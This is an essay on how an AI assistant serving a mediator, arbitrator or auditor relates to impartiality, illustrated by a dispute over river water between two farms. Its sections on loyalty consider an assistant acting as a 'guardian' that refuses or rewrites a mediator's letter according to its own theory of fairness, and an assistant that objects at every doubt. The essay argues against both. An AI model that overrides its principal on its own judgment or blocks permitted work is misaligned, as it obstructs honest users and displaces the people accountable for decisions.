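# How an AI assistant should serve someone who must be impartial

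## Who must be impartial, and what an AI assistant does for them

A person in an impartial role works between opposed sides and must not favour any of them. Mediators, arbitrators, sports referees, auditors and moderators hold such roles. Being impartial means, roughly, not letting who gains or loses affect one's work. Many people in these roles now use AI assistants, which are programs that use large language models to read documents, answer questions and draft text on request. Professional codes have long covered how the person should behave, but the question of how the assistant should behave is much newer. The answer depends a good deal on what the person has the power to do.

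### What each role may decide

A mediator helps two sides look for terms that both will accept but does not impose any. The mediator meets the sides together, and usually also meets each side alone in confidential sessions called caucuses. If the sides find no acceptable terms, they can still take the dispute to court. Some mediators mostly ask questions and carry offers between the sides. Others will assess the strength of each case or write a "mediator's proposal", a set of terms that each side can accept or reject. The British mediation body CEDR (2025), in its eleventh survey of civil and commercial mediators, put the number of cases in England and Wales at about 21,000 a year and the settlement rate at 87%.

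An arbitrator is a private judge who decides a dispute between two sides. They agree to this in a contract or after the dispute has begun, and courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's award. Referees also make rulings, within seconds and in front of a crowd, under rules that neither team can change during the match.

Auditors are a less obvious case, because no opposing parties appear before them. A company pays an auditor to examine its accounts, and its managers may want a flattering report, but the investors and lenders who rely on the report need an accurate one. The auditor can give, qualify or withhold an opinion, but cannot order either group to do anything. Moderators decide who talks next in a public meeting and for how long, or which posts stay up on a platform, and they can do this well without settling who is right.

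The *principal* is the person whose instructions the assistant follows, and every principal discussed here has a role that requires impartiality. A *party* is one of the opposing sides that the principal must treat impartially. An *absent party* is someone who takes no part in the proceeding but is affected by its outcome, such as the child in a custody mediation. The principal's *mandate* is the authority that the parties, the law or an institution gave them, along with its limits. An arbitrator's mandate covers only the questions that the parties submitted. A mediator's mandate usually comes from a written agreement to mediate, and a platform moderator's from the platform's rules.

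### What assistants do now

Mediators use AI assistants mostly to prepare for sessions. Sarah Cole, a law professor at Ohio State University, asked members of the International Academy of Mediators how they use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Mediation*, Cole (2026) reports that they use it to summarize the parties' position statements, create timelines, chart the parties' positions issue by issue, and research basic points of law. Some also have the assistant run a mock negotiation based on the offers made so far and their own experience of similar cases. The reported results came within 5% of the actual outcome, though Cole doesn't say how many cases that figure covers. Mediators use AI less often during the session, and then mostly in the breaks. Cole lists intake interviews, in which an assistant would question lawyers and clients before the meeting, only as a use that mediators imagine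 for the future.

AI assistants are usually promoted as saving time, and they seem to do so for some people. In an interview for Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, Cole described employment mediators in Southern California who handle several cases a day and use AI to summarise the briefs. Other mediators told Cole that their preparation now takes longer, because they have long exchanges with the assistant instead of reading. A few have tried AI and given it up.

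Assistants also suggest what the mediator should do next. Timken's *A Guide to AI-Enhanced Mediation* offers ready-made prompts for this. With one, the mediator asks the assistant to find each party's emotional triggers in the intake papers and name two techniques for calming things down. With another, the "negotiation ladder", the mediator asks it to work out how fast each side has been conceding, project a midpoint, and list the next three sums to propose to each party in private so as to land within 10% of that midpoint. Timken is a practitioner writing for other practitioners, so the guide shows what mediators can ask for but not how many do. A mediator who follows the ladder is using the assistant for much more than a summary, because they have accepted its view of where the case should settle.

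Mediators' proposals raise the same issue more openly. According to Mediation Magazine, mediators in commercial and employment cases give an assistant anonymised facts and ask what the proposal should be. Some do this before forming their own view, others afterwards as a check. *AI Mediation*, an article from the Program on Negotiation, a centre at Harvard Law School, describes a case in which such a figure may have helped produce a settlement even though the parties never saw it. Myer Sankary was mediating between a landlord who wanted $550,000 over a terminated lease and a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. He asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. Without disclosing it, he asked both sides whether they would accept ChatGPT's figure if they stayed deadlocked. They agreed, went back to bargaining, and settled at $270,000. The article attributes the settlement to the parties'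 wish not to let a chatbot decide. That is plausible, but one case cannot establish it, and the two figures may be close by chance.

One mediator whom Cole describes gives the pleadings to a closed AI system and has it write two full arbitrator's opinions, one in favor of each side. In the private session, the mediator shows a party the opinion that goes against them and says that an AI wrote it. Cole finds this "very compelling" for people who had not expected to lose.

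In arbitration, an AI's draft can become the actual award. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitrators in the United States, has launched what it calls an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the process. The AI summarises the parties' submissions and the parties can check the summary. The AI then analyses the case and drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews, revises and finalises. The association's own slides, *Practical Exposure to AI* (AAA-ICDR, 2026), describe the human as editing "if necessary", so the final award could match the AI's draft word for word. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must consent to its use. The association's claims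 of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of 35% or more therefore rested on tests at that point.

In other fields, assistants take different forms but do similar jobs. Auditors use AI to read contracts and pick out odd entries in a ledger. Platform moderators get a ranked queue of posts to review, often with a suggested action. Someone chairing a discussion can ask an assistant for a question that would bring in a quiet participant.

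The available figures suggest that AI use is uncommon among arbitrators. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) surveyed 219 of its members in late 2024, and fewer than one in five used generative AI in their work as neutrals. *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, a January 2026 article in the Daily Journal, describes what 15 arbitrators in Southern California told its author about their use of AI. Twelve did not use it in their work as neutrals, and only one said they used it actively, for summaries. Such a small, informal sample proves little, but the answers are consistent with the larger survey.

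Mediators seem readier than arbitrators to use AI. Of those who answered the CEDR survey, 64% had considered using it and 59% had used it. CEDR leaves unclear whether the 59% refers to all respondents or only to those who had considered using AI; if the latter, about 38% of respondents had used it. None reported using an AI tool in direct dealings with the parties, so mediators who give the parties a machine-written opinion are still unusual. The gap between the professions makes some sense, since the parties in the room can correct a mediator's misreading of a brief, while an arbitrator's misreading may end up in an enforceable award. But the surveys cover different countries and questions, and all of these numbers will soon be out of date.

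Opinions on what is proper follow a similar line. *AI and Technology in International Arbitration*, from the Norwegian law firm Schjødt, reports a survey in which 77% thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to calculate damages or costs, and 66% to summarise submissions and evidence. There was strong resistance to letting it draft the reasons for a decision. People may become more accepting of AI as they use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not, although people who already trusted it were presumably also the most likely to start using it.

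The parties to a dispute use AI assistants too. Alexander, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *International Dispute Resolution Survey*, asked companies and their lawyers about cross-border disputes, and an overwhelming majority of those who answered on litigation had used AI drafting tools. Even a mediator or arbitrator who avoids AI will therefore read a good deal of AI-written text.

### Serving someone who may not take a side

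Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, who wrote about online dispute resolution well before the present generation of AI, called the technology a "fourth party", after the two disputants and the mediator. Timken now applies the phrase to language models. It is partly accurate, since an assistant that proposes a settlement figure contributes more to the meeting than a telephone does. But it is slightly awkward, because an assistant has no share of the water, the rent or the damages to win and so is not a party in the sense defined above.

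An AI assistant does have someone to serve, which creates a difficulty when that person must be impartial. Developers build assistants to advance the aims of whoever is giving the instructions, and for most people that works well enough. A lawyer who asks for a more forceful letter wants to get the client more money, so the assistant can take the client's side. But a mediator has no client, and a more forceful letter to one party will usually help the other party get more.

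Lawyers' ethics rules already treat advocates and mediators differently. Timken draws on Formal Opinion 518 of the American Bar Association, which says that an advocate may exaggerate a client's willingness to walk away, because everyone in a negotiation expects some "puffery", but a lawyer acting as a mediator may not, because people take what a neutral tells them at face value. An assistant that drafts in an advocate's style can therefore get a mediator into trouble with a sentence that would be routine in an advocate's letter.

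An assistant that advances a mediator's aims will not necessarily be impartial, because impartiality is only one of those aims. Mediators also want the case to settle, preferably that day, and they want to work again. CEDR found that recommendations and repeat business from lawyers matter more as a mediator's career goes on. If one party's law firm sends the mediator ten cases a year and the other party's firm will never return, an assistant that served everything the mediator wants would have a reason to favor the first party.

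The assistant also can't just refuse to write anything one-sided. The mock opinion that finds against a party is one-sided on purpose, and using it may be fair if the other party gets the same treatment. Whether a piece of work is fair often depends on what the principal does with it next, which the assistant may never see.

### Two farms and a village

Suppose Farm A and Farm B draw on the same river and have asked a mediator to help them divide the 100 units of water it carries each day. Speaking privately to the mediator, A says it needs at least 45 units, and B says it needs at least 40. These figures are the farms' *limits*, the worst terms each would accept, and neither farm knows the other's.

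If the farms take all the water, A's share can be anywhere from 45 units to 60, which would leave B with its minimum of 40. This 15-unit range is the *zone of agreement*, the set of outcomes that every party would accept. Within it, both farms do at least as well as they would without a deal, and every unit that one gains the other loses.

A also has twice as much land as B. If the farms divided the water in proportion to land, A would get about 67 units and B about 33, which B would turn down. An equal split of 50 each falls inside the zone, and the zone's midpoint gives A 52.5 and B 47.5.

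A village downstream needs 10 units left in the river. It has no seat at the mediation, and the farms' agreement to mediate does not mention it. If the farms leave those 10 units in the river, they have 90 to share, and A's share must be between 45 and 50. A deal is still possible, but the range they can bargain over shrinks from 15 units to 5.

The mediator is the principal here, the farms are the parties and the village is an absent party. Suppose the mediator gives the assistant notes from both private sessions, including each farm's limit, and asks for a number that both farms will agree to. Giving A 46 units would meet that request, and so would giving it 59. The choice determines which farm gets the other 13 units of water a day, and the mediator hasn't said which to choose.

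## What impartiality means and what it does not

The mediator in the river dispute could also tell the assistant to be impartial, but the assistant would still need to know which of its actions the instruction covers and between whom it must be impartial.

### Impartial in what, and between whom

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality in terms of a kind of action and a group of people, and later writers often start from his definition. According to his encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (2005), a person is impartial toward a group in a certain kind of action if and only if it makes no difference at all to how they perform it which members of the group gain or lose. Gert's example is a teacher who grades everyone's exams impartially but favors the boys when choosing whom to call on.

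In the water case, G might be the two farms, and R might be the time each farm gets to speak, the wording of the summaries or the number the mediator proposes. A mediator who gives the farms equal time but proposes 59 units for Farm A because she likes its owner is impartial with respect to speaking time but not with respect to the number she proposes.

Whether someone is impartial also depends on the group, G. Suppose the mediator always lets the village go short because only the farms can turn her proposal down. She may be impartial between the two farms, but not among the farms and the village. Gert argues that there can be no impartial method for choosing the group, because impartiality only makes sense once there is a group to apply it to. An assistant therefore can't tell from the word "impartial" whether the village counts. It has to get the answer from the principal's mandate or from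 someone with the authority to extend it.

Even with R and G settled, more than one number is possible. An equal split gives Farm A 50 units, and the midpoint of the zone of agreement gives it 52.5. A mediator could use either rule without caring which farm gains, so two impartial mediators could propose different numbers. Formal theories of fair division give reasons for preferring one rule to another, but the definition of impartiality does not. Gert similarly argues that if impartial and equally well-informed judges always agreed, every split decision of the United States Supreme Court would prove that at least one judge was partial. The mediator would be partial if she worked out both numbers first and then chose the midpoint because it gives Farm A more, even though an impartial colleague might also propose 52.5.

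In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that Gert's definition excludes too much, because many good rules specify who should benefit. A manager who gives bigger bonuses to more productive workers is influenced by who benefits, but this is not favoritism. Hooker proposes instead that people apply a rule impartially when they are guided only by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant. Suppose the farms' old contract gives priority in a drought to whichever farm keeps cattle, and only Farm B does. An arbitrator who enforces the contract gives B more water because of a fact about B, and is doing the job properly. Gert could reply that the arbitrator is responding to the cattle and would do the same for A if A kept them. Still, Hooker's definition seems easier for arbitrators, referees and platform moderators to use, because they have rules to apply.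 Gert's is more helpful for a mediator, who has few rules about the outcome.

Someone can also follow a rule and still be partial, because rules leave room for judgement. Hooker imagines Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution to a joint project. Ivan counts physical strength for more than planning because he likes strong people. His reading of "contribution" is reasonable, but he is still partial. An assistant could make much the same mistake by choosing words that are each defensible but all favour one side.

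Impartiality is also not enough to make a decision right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a parent who promises an heirloom to one son, Phil, then flips a coin to choose between him and his brother. The coin flip is impartial, but the parent has ignored the promise. A mediator who drew lots for every unit of water between 45 and 60 would also be impartial, but neither farm would welcome that method.

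### Ideas that are easy to confuse with impartiality

*Neutrality* usually means taking no position on the matter in dispute. An arbitrator who rules for Farm A has taken a position but may have been impartial throughout. Mediators generally try to stay neutral about the outcome while keeping firm control of the process. For *Neutrality in Mediation*, Douglas interviewed ten mediators at a community mediation service in Brisbane. They often described neutrality as having no stake in the result, because the dispute and its solution belong to the parties. But a person can take no position for partial reasons, as when a mediator notices an arithmetic mistake in a draft and keeps quiet because it helps Farm A.

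*Independence* means having no tie to a party, such as pay or kinship, that could influence judgement. A referee whose sister plays for the home team is not independent, but may still call every foul correctly. Another referee may be independent of both teams but biased by a dislike of the visitors.

*Objectivity* means letting evidence and sound reasoning decide what one believes. Suppose a mediator who badly wants a settlement tells each farm that it would do worse in court than she expects, exaggerating equally to both. She favors neither farm, but she isn't being objective, because she is misleading them. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) tells lawyers who mediate not to make misleading statements about the strength of a party's case, and it makes no exception for misleading everyone equally. One of Cole's mediators uses paired mock opinions, which may be even-handed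 but come close to breaking this rule because they can't both be good forecasts of what an arbitrator would decide.

*Equal treatment* means doing the same for everyone. Gert describes a baseball umpire who feels unappreciated and changes the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, every three innings, without caring which team this helps. He is a bad umpire because he treats identical pitches differently, but he is still impartial between the teams. Someone can also treat everyone equally and be partial. A chair could choose to give each speaker exactly ten minutes because one of them needs an interpreter and will get through half as much.

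*Balance* means giving each side similar space or weight, which causes problems when one side has better evidence. Suppose the farms disagree about how much water the river carries in August. Farm A has ten years of gauge readings that show about 80 units. Farm B has a neighbor who remembers the river as always full. A summary that gave each farm one paragraph and concluded that they disagree about summer flows would look fair but mislead anyone who relied on it, an error called *false balance*. If the assistant played down the readings so that B would not look weak, it would also fail Gert's test, because the prospect of B losing would have influenced the wording. An impartial summary describes each farm's evidence, and would describe it the same way if the gauge readings were B's.

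How the principal should use such a summary depends on the role. An arbitrator has to decide how much water there is, so the award should reflect the difference in evidence. A mediator might just ask B privately how it would answer the readings in court. An auditor who reported only that the managers' valuation of a warehouse differs from market prices would fail the investors who rely on the accounts.

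### What the professions require

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, is the main general code for mediators in the United States. It defines impartiality as freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice. Mediators who can't be impartial must turn the case down, or withdraw if they have already started. The code is more flexible about ties to the parties. A mediator must disclose any past or present relationship that might raise doubts, but can usually carry on if all the parties agree, unless the conflict might reasonably seem to undermine the whole mediation. The parties can therefore often waive the requirement of independence, but not that of impartiality. The code also allows one party to pay more of the mediator's fee than the other, as long as this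 does not affect how the mediator behaves.

Mediators must also avoid conduct that *looks* partial, which is harder to define. A joint committee is now reviewing the Model Standards, and Best (2026) argues in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* that a code should only define conduct, because nobody can control or consistently measure what other people perceive. Best is criticizing a rule about relationships formed after a mediation ends, but the argument would apply just as well to the general duty to avoid seeming partial, because a party unhappy with how the mediation is going can see bias in almost anything.

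Courts deal with this problem by asking what an imaginary observer would think, rather than what the actual parties think. In English law, a judge should not hear a case if a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see a real possibility of bias. The House of Lords settled that wording in *Porter v Magill* (2001), and the UK Supreme Court applied the test to an arbitrator in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). The arbitrator had accepted work in related cases without telling one of the parties. The court held that he should have disclosed it, but that the observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias. In the United States, a federal statute disqualifies a judge whose impartiality people might reasonably question. These tests address much of Best's complaint, since a party's suspicion isn't enough to disqualify a judge. However, judges still have to guess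 what the observer would think.

Auditors must follow a stricter rule. The international ethics code for accountants requires independence "of mind", which means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. It also requires independence "in appearance", which means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think the auditor's judgement is compromised. An auditor who owns shares in the company she audits breaks the code even if her report is flawless, and the company cannot permit her to keep them. One good reason this differs from mediation is that the investors who rely on the audit are not present to consent.

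An AI assistant has no shares or relatives, but its developer may be one of the parties or do a lot of business with one. Even if the assistant's work were entirely impartial, the fair-minded observer would want to know about the connection. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) cover language models under the heading of technology. They advise mediators to get informed consent from all the parties before using such tools and to evaluate the tools regularly. A mediator who followed this advice could mention who made the assistant when asking for consent.

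### Whose story frames the dispute

These rules mostly concern prejudice in the mediator's mind or ties to one of the parties. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin looked instead at how people talk during mediation. For *Practice and Paradox* (1991), they taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programs in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. They saw neutrality as something that happens, or fails to happen, in how a mediator handles the parties' stories, rather than as a quality the mediator has or lacks.

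Cobb and Rifkin argue that the party who speaks first has an advantage. That party's story presents the speaker as having behaved well and the other side as having behaved badly. The mediator then asks about the issues the story raised, which seems natural, but the other party ends up answering accusations instead of giving their own account. The mediator may have no preference and still help one side's version become the framework for the whole session. To prevent this, Cobb and Rifkin argue, the mediator has to help the second speaker build an alternative story.

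*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) describes a videotaped mediation in which something like this happened. Sheila said that she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and never got them back. The mediator first asked Sheila what had been going on, then suggested giving Doreen "a chance to respond" and asked her to tell them what happened "as she sees it". The mediator also said more than once that things must be stressful for Sheila. Doreen eventually asked why nobody had said this to her, and why Sheila had been allowed to speak twice. The mediator denied taking sides, and ended the session after an argument. The mediator had several years of experience and said that nobody had accused her of bias before.

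Garcia and colleagues explain why Doreen perceived bias, but they do not claim that the mediator was biased. They also studied only one case, because the complaint was so unusual. But the remedy they propose is easy to apply. The mediator could have thanked Sheila, said that it was now Doreen's turn to describe what happened, and promised both of them a chance to reply.

The same thing can easily happen in writing. An assistant might summarize the water dispute by saying that Farm A accuses Farm B of taking too much and that B denies it. It might instead say that the river no longer carries enough for both farms and that they disagree about how to share it. Both summaries could be accurate, but the first makes the mediation about B's behavior, perhaps only because the assistant read A's statement first.

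*Multipartiality* means actively supporting each side in turn instead of staying equally distant from everyone. A multipartial mediator helps Farm A state its case as well as it can, then does the same for Farm B. Some codes already include something close to this. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts defines impartiality to include a commitment to assist all participants, and Arkansas's rules for mediators have a similar phrase about aiding all parties. Multipartiality is compatible with Gert's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gert treats impartiality as a property of a set of decisions, so an act that helps one party can belong to an impartial set.

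It is less clear that multipartiality works well in practice. Rifkin and two colleagues had argued that neutrality combines impartiality with equidistance, their term for temporarily siding with each party to help them express their views, and that the two conflict. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, challenged the assumption that equidistance is part of neutrality. A party who watches the mediator help the other side also doesn't know whether their own turn will come, or whether the help will be as good. An assistant may reduce this problem by drafting the best version of both cases before anyone meets, so that the mediator can compare them. But equal effort may not help both parties equally, because a party with a good lawyer gains little from a well-drafted statement, while a party who has never written one may gain a great deal.

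Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, goes further, suggesting that a standard of neutrality may make existing unfairness worse and asking whether an "ethic of partiality" should replace it. Douglas found that the mediators in Brisbane still valued neutrality, but understood it largely as respecting the parties' right to decide for themselves. Their view seems a better guide for an assistant than a general permission to be partial. Cobb and Rifkin show that a mediator can't avoid influencing the conversation, but helping someone tell their own story is an easier kind of influence to defend than helping them win.

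### When one party understands less

Suppose the farms are close to a deal that gives Farm A 57 units and Farm B 43. The draft includes "pro rata curtailment" in dry years. Farm A's lawyer knows what this means, but Farm B's owner has no lawyer and privately asks the mediator's assistant to explain it. The term means that both shares fall by the same percentage. If the river carried 10% less water, A would get 51.3 units, which is above its limit of 45, but B would get 38.7, which is below its limit of 40.

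Farm B will probably now ask for a larger share or a different clause, and either would be worse for Farm A. The best reason for thinking that the explanation breaches impartiality is that the assistant has helped only one party, and the other is likely to lose out as a result.

Explaining the term helped farm B, but by Gert's definition the assistant still treated the farms impartially if the prospect of B gaining did not influence its decision to explain. It meets that test if it would have explained the term to A just as readily. Saying nothing would also have helped someone, since A would have kept the benefit of B's confusion. And a mediated settlement is supposed to rest on the parties' informed consent, and B could hardly consent to a clause it did not understand. The Model Standards say that if a party seems to have trouble understanding the issues or the settlement options, the mediator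 should look for adjustments that would make understanding possible. The family mediation standards go further and require mediators to address language barriers, literacy and financial pressure when these might keep a party from taking part properly.

Susan Nauss Exon and Tom Watts, however, warn in the American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* that a mediator who protects a less powerful party may breach the duty to appear impartial, even with good intentions. The mediator may also be wrong about who needs help. Garcia and colleagues think Sheila's mediator may have given her extra support because she fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat voice, while Doreen seemed calm and attentive. Doreen couldn't correct that impression because nobody told her it was affecting the session. Stulberg argues in *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981) that a commitment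 to neutrality keeps mediators' conduct responsible. Parties may also find it hard to trust a mediator if they don't know when that mediator will step in to help the other side.

Under Formal Opinion 518, a lawyer-mediator may give legal information but not legal advice, and should not tell a party that a deal is in their best interest. The mediator may still give truthful information that makes the answer obvious. It seems, then, that the mediator may tell B that 43 units would become 38.7 in a dry year, but may not tell B not to sign. CPR's *The Mediator's Tightrope* similarly allows a mediator to explain how courts generally read a contract clause, but not what a particular party should do about it. Information and advice can be very hard to tell apart. The American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* describes a hypothetical mediator who tells a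 party without a lawyer that "only YOU can decide what is best for you", then gives an opinion that plainly points towards accepting $10,000. The article concludes that Opinion 518 probably permits this.

On balance, explaining the term does not breach impartiality, as long as the assistant would do the same for either party and does not give advice. It would often be better to explain it openly. Garcia and colleagues suggest that mediators announce when they intend to give one party extra help, so that the other can agree or say that they need help too. The assistant can easily be open about a technical term by putting a short definition and a worked dry-year example in the draft that both farms receive, without mentioning who asked. Farm A's lawyer may not need the explanation but would have little reason to object.

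Other inequalities have nothing to do with understanding. If Farm A can afford two years in court and Farm B can't survive one bad summer, B may knowingly accept a poor deal, and its limit may be as low as 40 for that reason. A mediator who moved Farm A's share from 57 to 50 because B is poorer would be influenced by which farm gains, and so would not be impartial between them. On Hooker's account, the mediator would be impartial if the law or the farms' own agreement contained a rule protecting the poorer farm, because the mediator would then be applying that rule. Even without such a rule, mediators are expected under Arkansas's rules to raise questions about whether a proposal is fair and workable while remaining impartial, and the family mediation standards suggest ending a mediation that is heading for an unconscionable agreement. But an assistant that quietly shifted the number in B's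 favor would be using a power that nobody had given the mediator.

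## To whom the assistant owes loyalty

The mediator can misuse her position too. Suppose the draft still gives Farm A 57 units and Farm B 43, and B is holding out for 48. The mediator asks the assistant for a firm letter to B about the weak points in B's legal case and the cost of going to court, but doesn't ask for a letter to A. Everything in the letter would be accurate. Whether the assistant should write it depends largely on whom the assistant serves.

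An AI assistant is loyal to a person or a purpose if its developers and the people who deploy it have set it up to advance that person's aims or that purpose, whether or not it has feelings about either.

### Four answers to one request

One view is that the assistant should act as the mediator's instrument. It would make the letter as persuasive as it could. It might point out a mistake about the law, since the mediator would want to know, but it would not ask what Farm A was getting. This view has considerable merit, because the mediator may have sent A a harsher letter yesterday, and she knows the farms and the local judges much better than the assistant does. But such an assistant would serve her wish for repeat business as readily as any other aim.

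Alternatively, the assistant could serve the mediator's *role*. It would follow her instructions because doing so normally helps carry out the role, and it would stop following them where they went against it. This assistant would usually write the letter as well. Mediators put pressure on parties one at a time and in private, so a letter to one farm isn't suspicious in itself. The assistant might ask whether A has had a similar letter, or offer to draft one. If the mediator replied that she was leaving A alone because its lawyers bring her work, the assistant would have no reason to press B for her.

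The assistant might instead owe duties to *both parties*, as if the farms had hired it together. The letter would then be a problem even if A got one too, because persuading B to give up five units harms B. The assistant's duty to tell B that A would accept as little as 45 units would also conflict with its duty to A to keep that secret.

Or the assistant could act as an independent *guardian* of fairness and decide for itself what the farms ought to get. If it concluded that an equal split was fair, it would refuse to write the letter, or write to A instead. If it concluded that water should be divided in proportion to land, it would consider even 43 units too much for B and might make the letter harsher than the mediator wanted. But the farms chose a mediator who cannot impose terms on them, and neither chose the assistant's theory of fairness.

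An assistant that serves the mediator and one that serves her role will often behave alike. A conscientious mediator wants to be impartial, so an assistant that served her considered aims would also ask about Farm A. The two differ mainly when the mediator knows she is favoring A and doesn't mind, or when she is favoring A but sincerely believes she isn't. Such cases may be rare, but B most needs protection in them.

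### The argument from delegated authority

The main argument for loyalty to the role starts from where the mediator's authority comes from. It goes roughly like this:

1. The mediator's authority in the dispute comes from her mandate.
2. Nobody can delegate authority that they lack.
3. An instruction to do something outside the mandate therefore carries no authority and has no claim on the assistant.

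The mandate is the source of only some of the mediator's authority over the assistant. She pays for the subscription, and if she asks for a birthday poem or a holiday itinerary, the farms have no say in it. The argument must therefore be limited to work in which she uses her role. The letter to Farm B is such work, because B will take it seriously only if it comes from the mediator, and it may draw on things B told her in confidence. If a neighbor with no part in the dispute wanted a letter urging B to settle, the assistant could write it, and B could ignore it.

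Mandates can also change, and who can change them depends on who gave them. If both farms agreed that the mediator should pick a figure and argue for it, she would have the power to write a letter arguing for 43 units. Farm A alone could not give her that power. Two football teams could not release a referee from the offside rule even if both agreed, because the sport's governing bodies set the rule.

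The claim about delegation has some support in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent has the authority that the principal expressly gives, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. An agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery can choose the courier, but one who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. The paper adds that a principal's authority never supersedes the law, so an agent can't acquire a right to break the law by being told to. The argument for loyalty to the role extends this principle to the mandate, so that a principal can't authorize an agent to breach it either. That extension seems reasonable, since a mandate usually rests on a contract or an institution's rules, but the two kinds of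 limit differ. The principal sets the $100 limit for the agent, whereas the duty of impartiality limits the principal herself.

A harder objection is that anyone may write to Farm B, so the mediator is not delegating any authority when she asks the assistant to draft a letter. This is partly right. The argument shows that the assistant has no *obligation* to follow an instruction outside the mandate, but not that following it would be wrong. That conclusion requires another premise, that it is wrong to knowingly help someone break a duty they owe to others. Most people accept this, and the law often does too. In England, someone who dishonestly helps a trustee breach a trust can be liable for the loss, even if they owed the beneficiaries no duty of their own. Given this premise, the assistant should not write the letter if the mediator is clearly using it to favor A. The premise doesn't apply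 to unclear cases, because nobody can knowingly help with a breach they have no good reason to believe is happening.

The assistant often won't know what the mandate is. The mediator may never have uploaded the agreement to mediate. The assistant may see only one request from a week's work, and mediators vary widely in how hard they push. Someone might also mislead the assistant, for instance by falsely claiming in Farm A's position statement that both farms had authorized the mediator to press B.

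*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI assistant Claude should behave, recommends imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message and choosing the best policy for the whole group. Suppose 1,000 mediators ask for a firm letter to one party, and 20 of them are trying to favor the other. An assistant that objected to 90% of the improper requests and only 10% of the proper ones would object 116 times, and 98 of those objections would be mistaken. The figures are invented, but something similar will happen whenever most mediators are honest and the assistant makes some mistakes. Refusing at every doubt would therefore mostly obstruct honest mediators. A question would hinder them much less, since they can reply, for example, that the other party got its letter on Tuesday.

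The difficulty of interpreting the mandate is a reason to give the mediator the benefit of the doubt, but not to abandon the mandate. Human agents also work from incomplete instructions, and the law requires only that they understand their authority reasonably. Even an assistant that was purely an instrument would have to interpret its instructions.

The mediator is also the one who answers for the letter. If Farm B complains, she may lose her place on a panel of mediators, but nobody can discipline the software. Riedl and Desai note that the law controls human agents partly through financial and even criminal penalties, which software agents do not face. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) similarly doubts that the usual tools for controlling agents, such as incentives and enforcement, will work well on AI. On this view, the person who bears the consequences should make the decisions.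 An assistant that checks the mediator's conduct may even make her less careful, because she can tell herself that it would have objected if anything were wrong.

That last worry is serious, but a mediator is answerable in practice only if somebody can find out what she did. Farm B will see a firm letter and won't see that A received nothing, and the confidentiality of mediation makes the difference harder to discover. Being answerable for a decision also doesn't entitle someone to everybody's help in carrying it out. An audit partner signs the opinion and answers for it, but a trainee should still refuse if the partner asks for help hiding a missing invoice. The objection does show that the assistant should not take over the decision. It can decline to help with a clear breach and leave the mediator in charge of the mediation.

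On balance, the argument supports a modest loyalty to the mediator's role. The assistant should presume that the mediator's instructions are proper, ask when there is a specific reason for doubt, and not help when the breach is plain. When in doubt, it would ask whether a mediator may treat B this way, which the agreement to mediate and the professional codes can often answer. Judging whether 43 units is fair to B would be a guardian's job, and loyalty to the role does not extend that far.

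### Loyalty to a purpose

The law has long had something similar to loyalty to a role rather than a person. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a company director, has discretion over another's affairs and must not use it for their own ends. Many fiduciaries serve particular people, but the trustees of a charity serve a purpose. If someone leaves money to keep a river clean, the trustees must spend it on the river, although no individual can claim the money as theirs. In England and in American states, the attorney general can go to court to hold such trustees to the purpose.

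The comparison helps explain how an assistant can decline an instruction without claiming to know better than the person who gave it. A clerk who refuses to charge the trustees' holiday to a river charity's account doesn't have to disagree with them about what is good for rivers. The charity's purpose is in a document they can all read, and a holiday is plainly not part of it.

A purpose can still mislead an assistant if it is too simple. Suppose the assistant thought the purpose of mediation was to get a settlement. The best plan might then be to press whichever farm gives in more easily, which would be B if B is short of money. An assistant loyal to this purpose would readily write the one-sided letter. An assistant needs to pursue the mediator's aim within the limits of the role, which include the duty of impartiality and the parties' right to decide for themselves.

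Fiduciary law also helps show what is wrong with an assistant that is loyal to both farms. The law allows one fiduciary to serve several people whose interests differ. For example, a trustee may hold a fund that pays income to a widow for life and then goes to her children, and the trustee must be even-handed between them. But the widow and her children have interests in a single fund, and the person who set up the trust decided in advance what each would get. The farms have no such instructions. Inside the zone of agreement, one farm's gain is the other's loss. An assistant that tried to do as much good as possible for the two together could therefore favor a deal over no deal, but it would count every division in the zone as equally good, so its loyalty would give it no guidance on the question that divides the farms.

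Lawyers' rules reflect the same difficulty. In the United States, a lawyer generally can't represent two clients who are suing each other in the same case, even if both agree. The assistant still owes the farms some duties, such as not lying to either of them or misusing what they tell it in confidence. But people owe duties like these to many people they don't act for. A surveyor who works for a buyer shouldn't lie to the seller, but that doesn't make the surveyor loyal to the seller.

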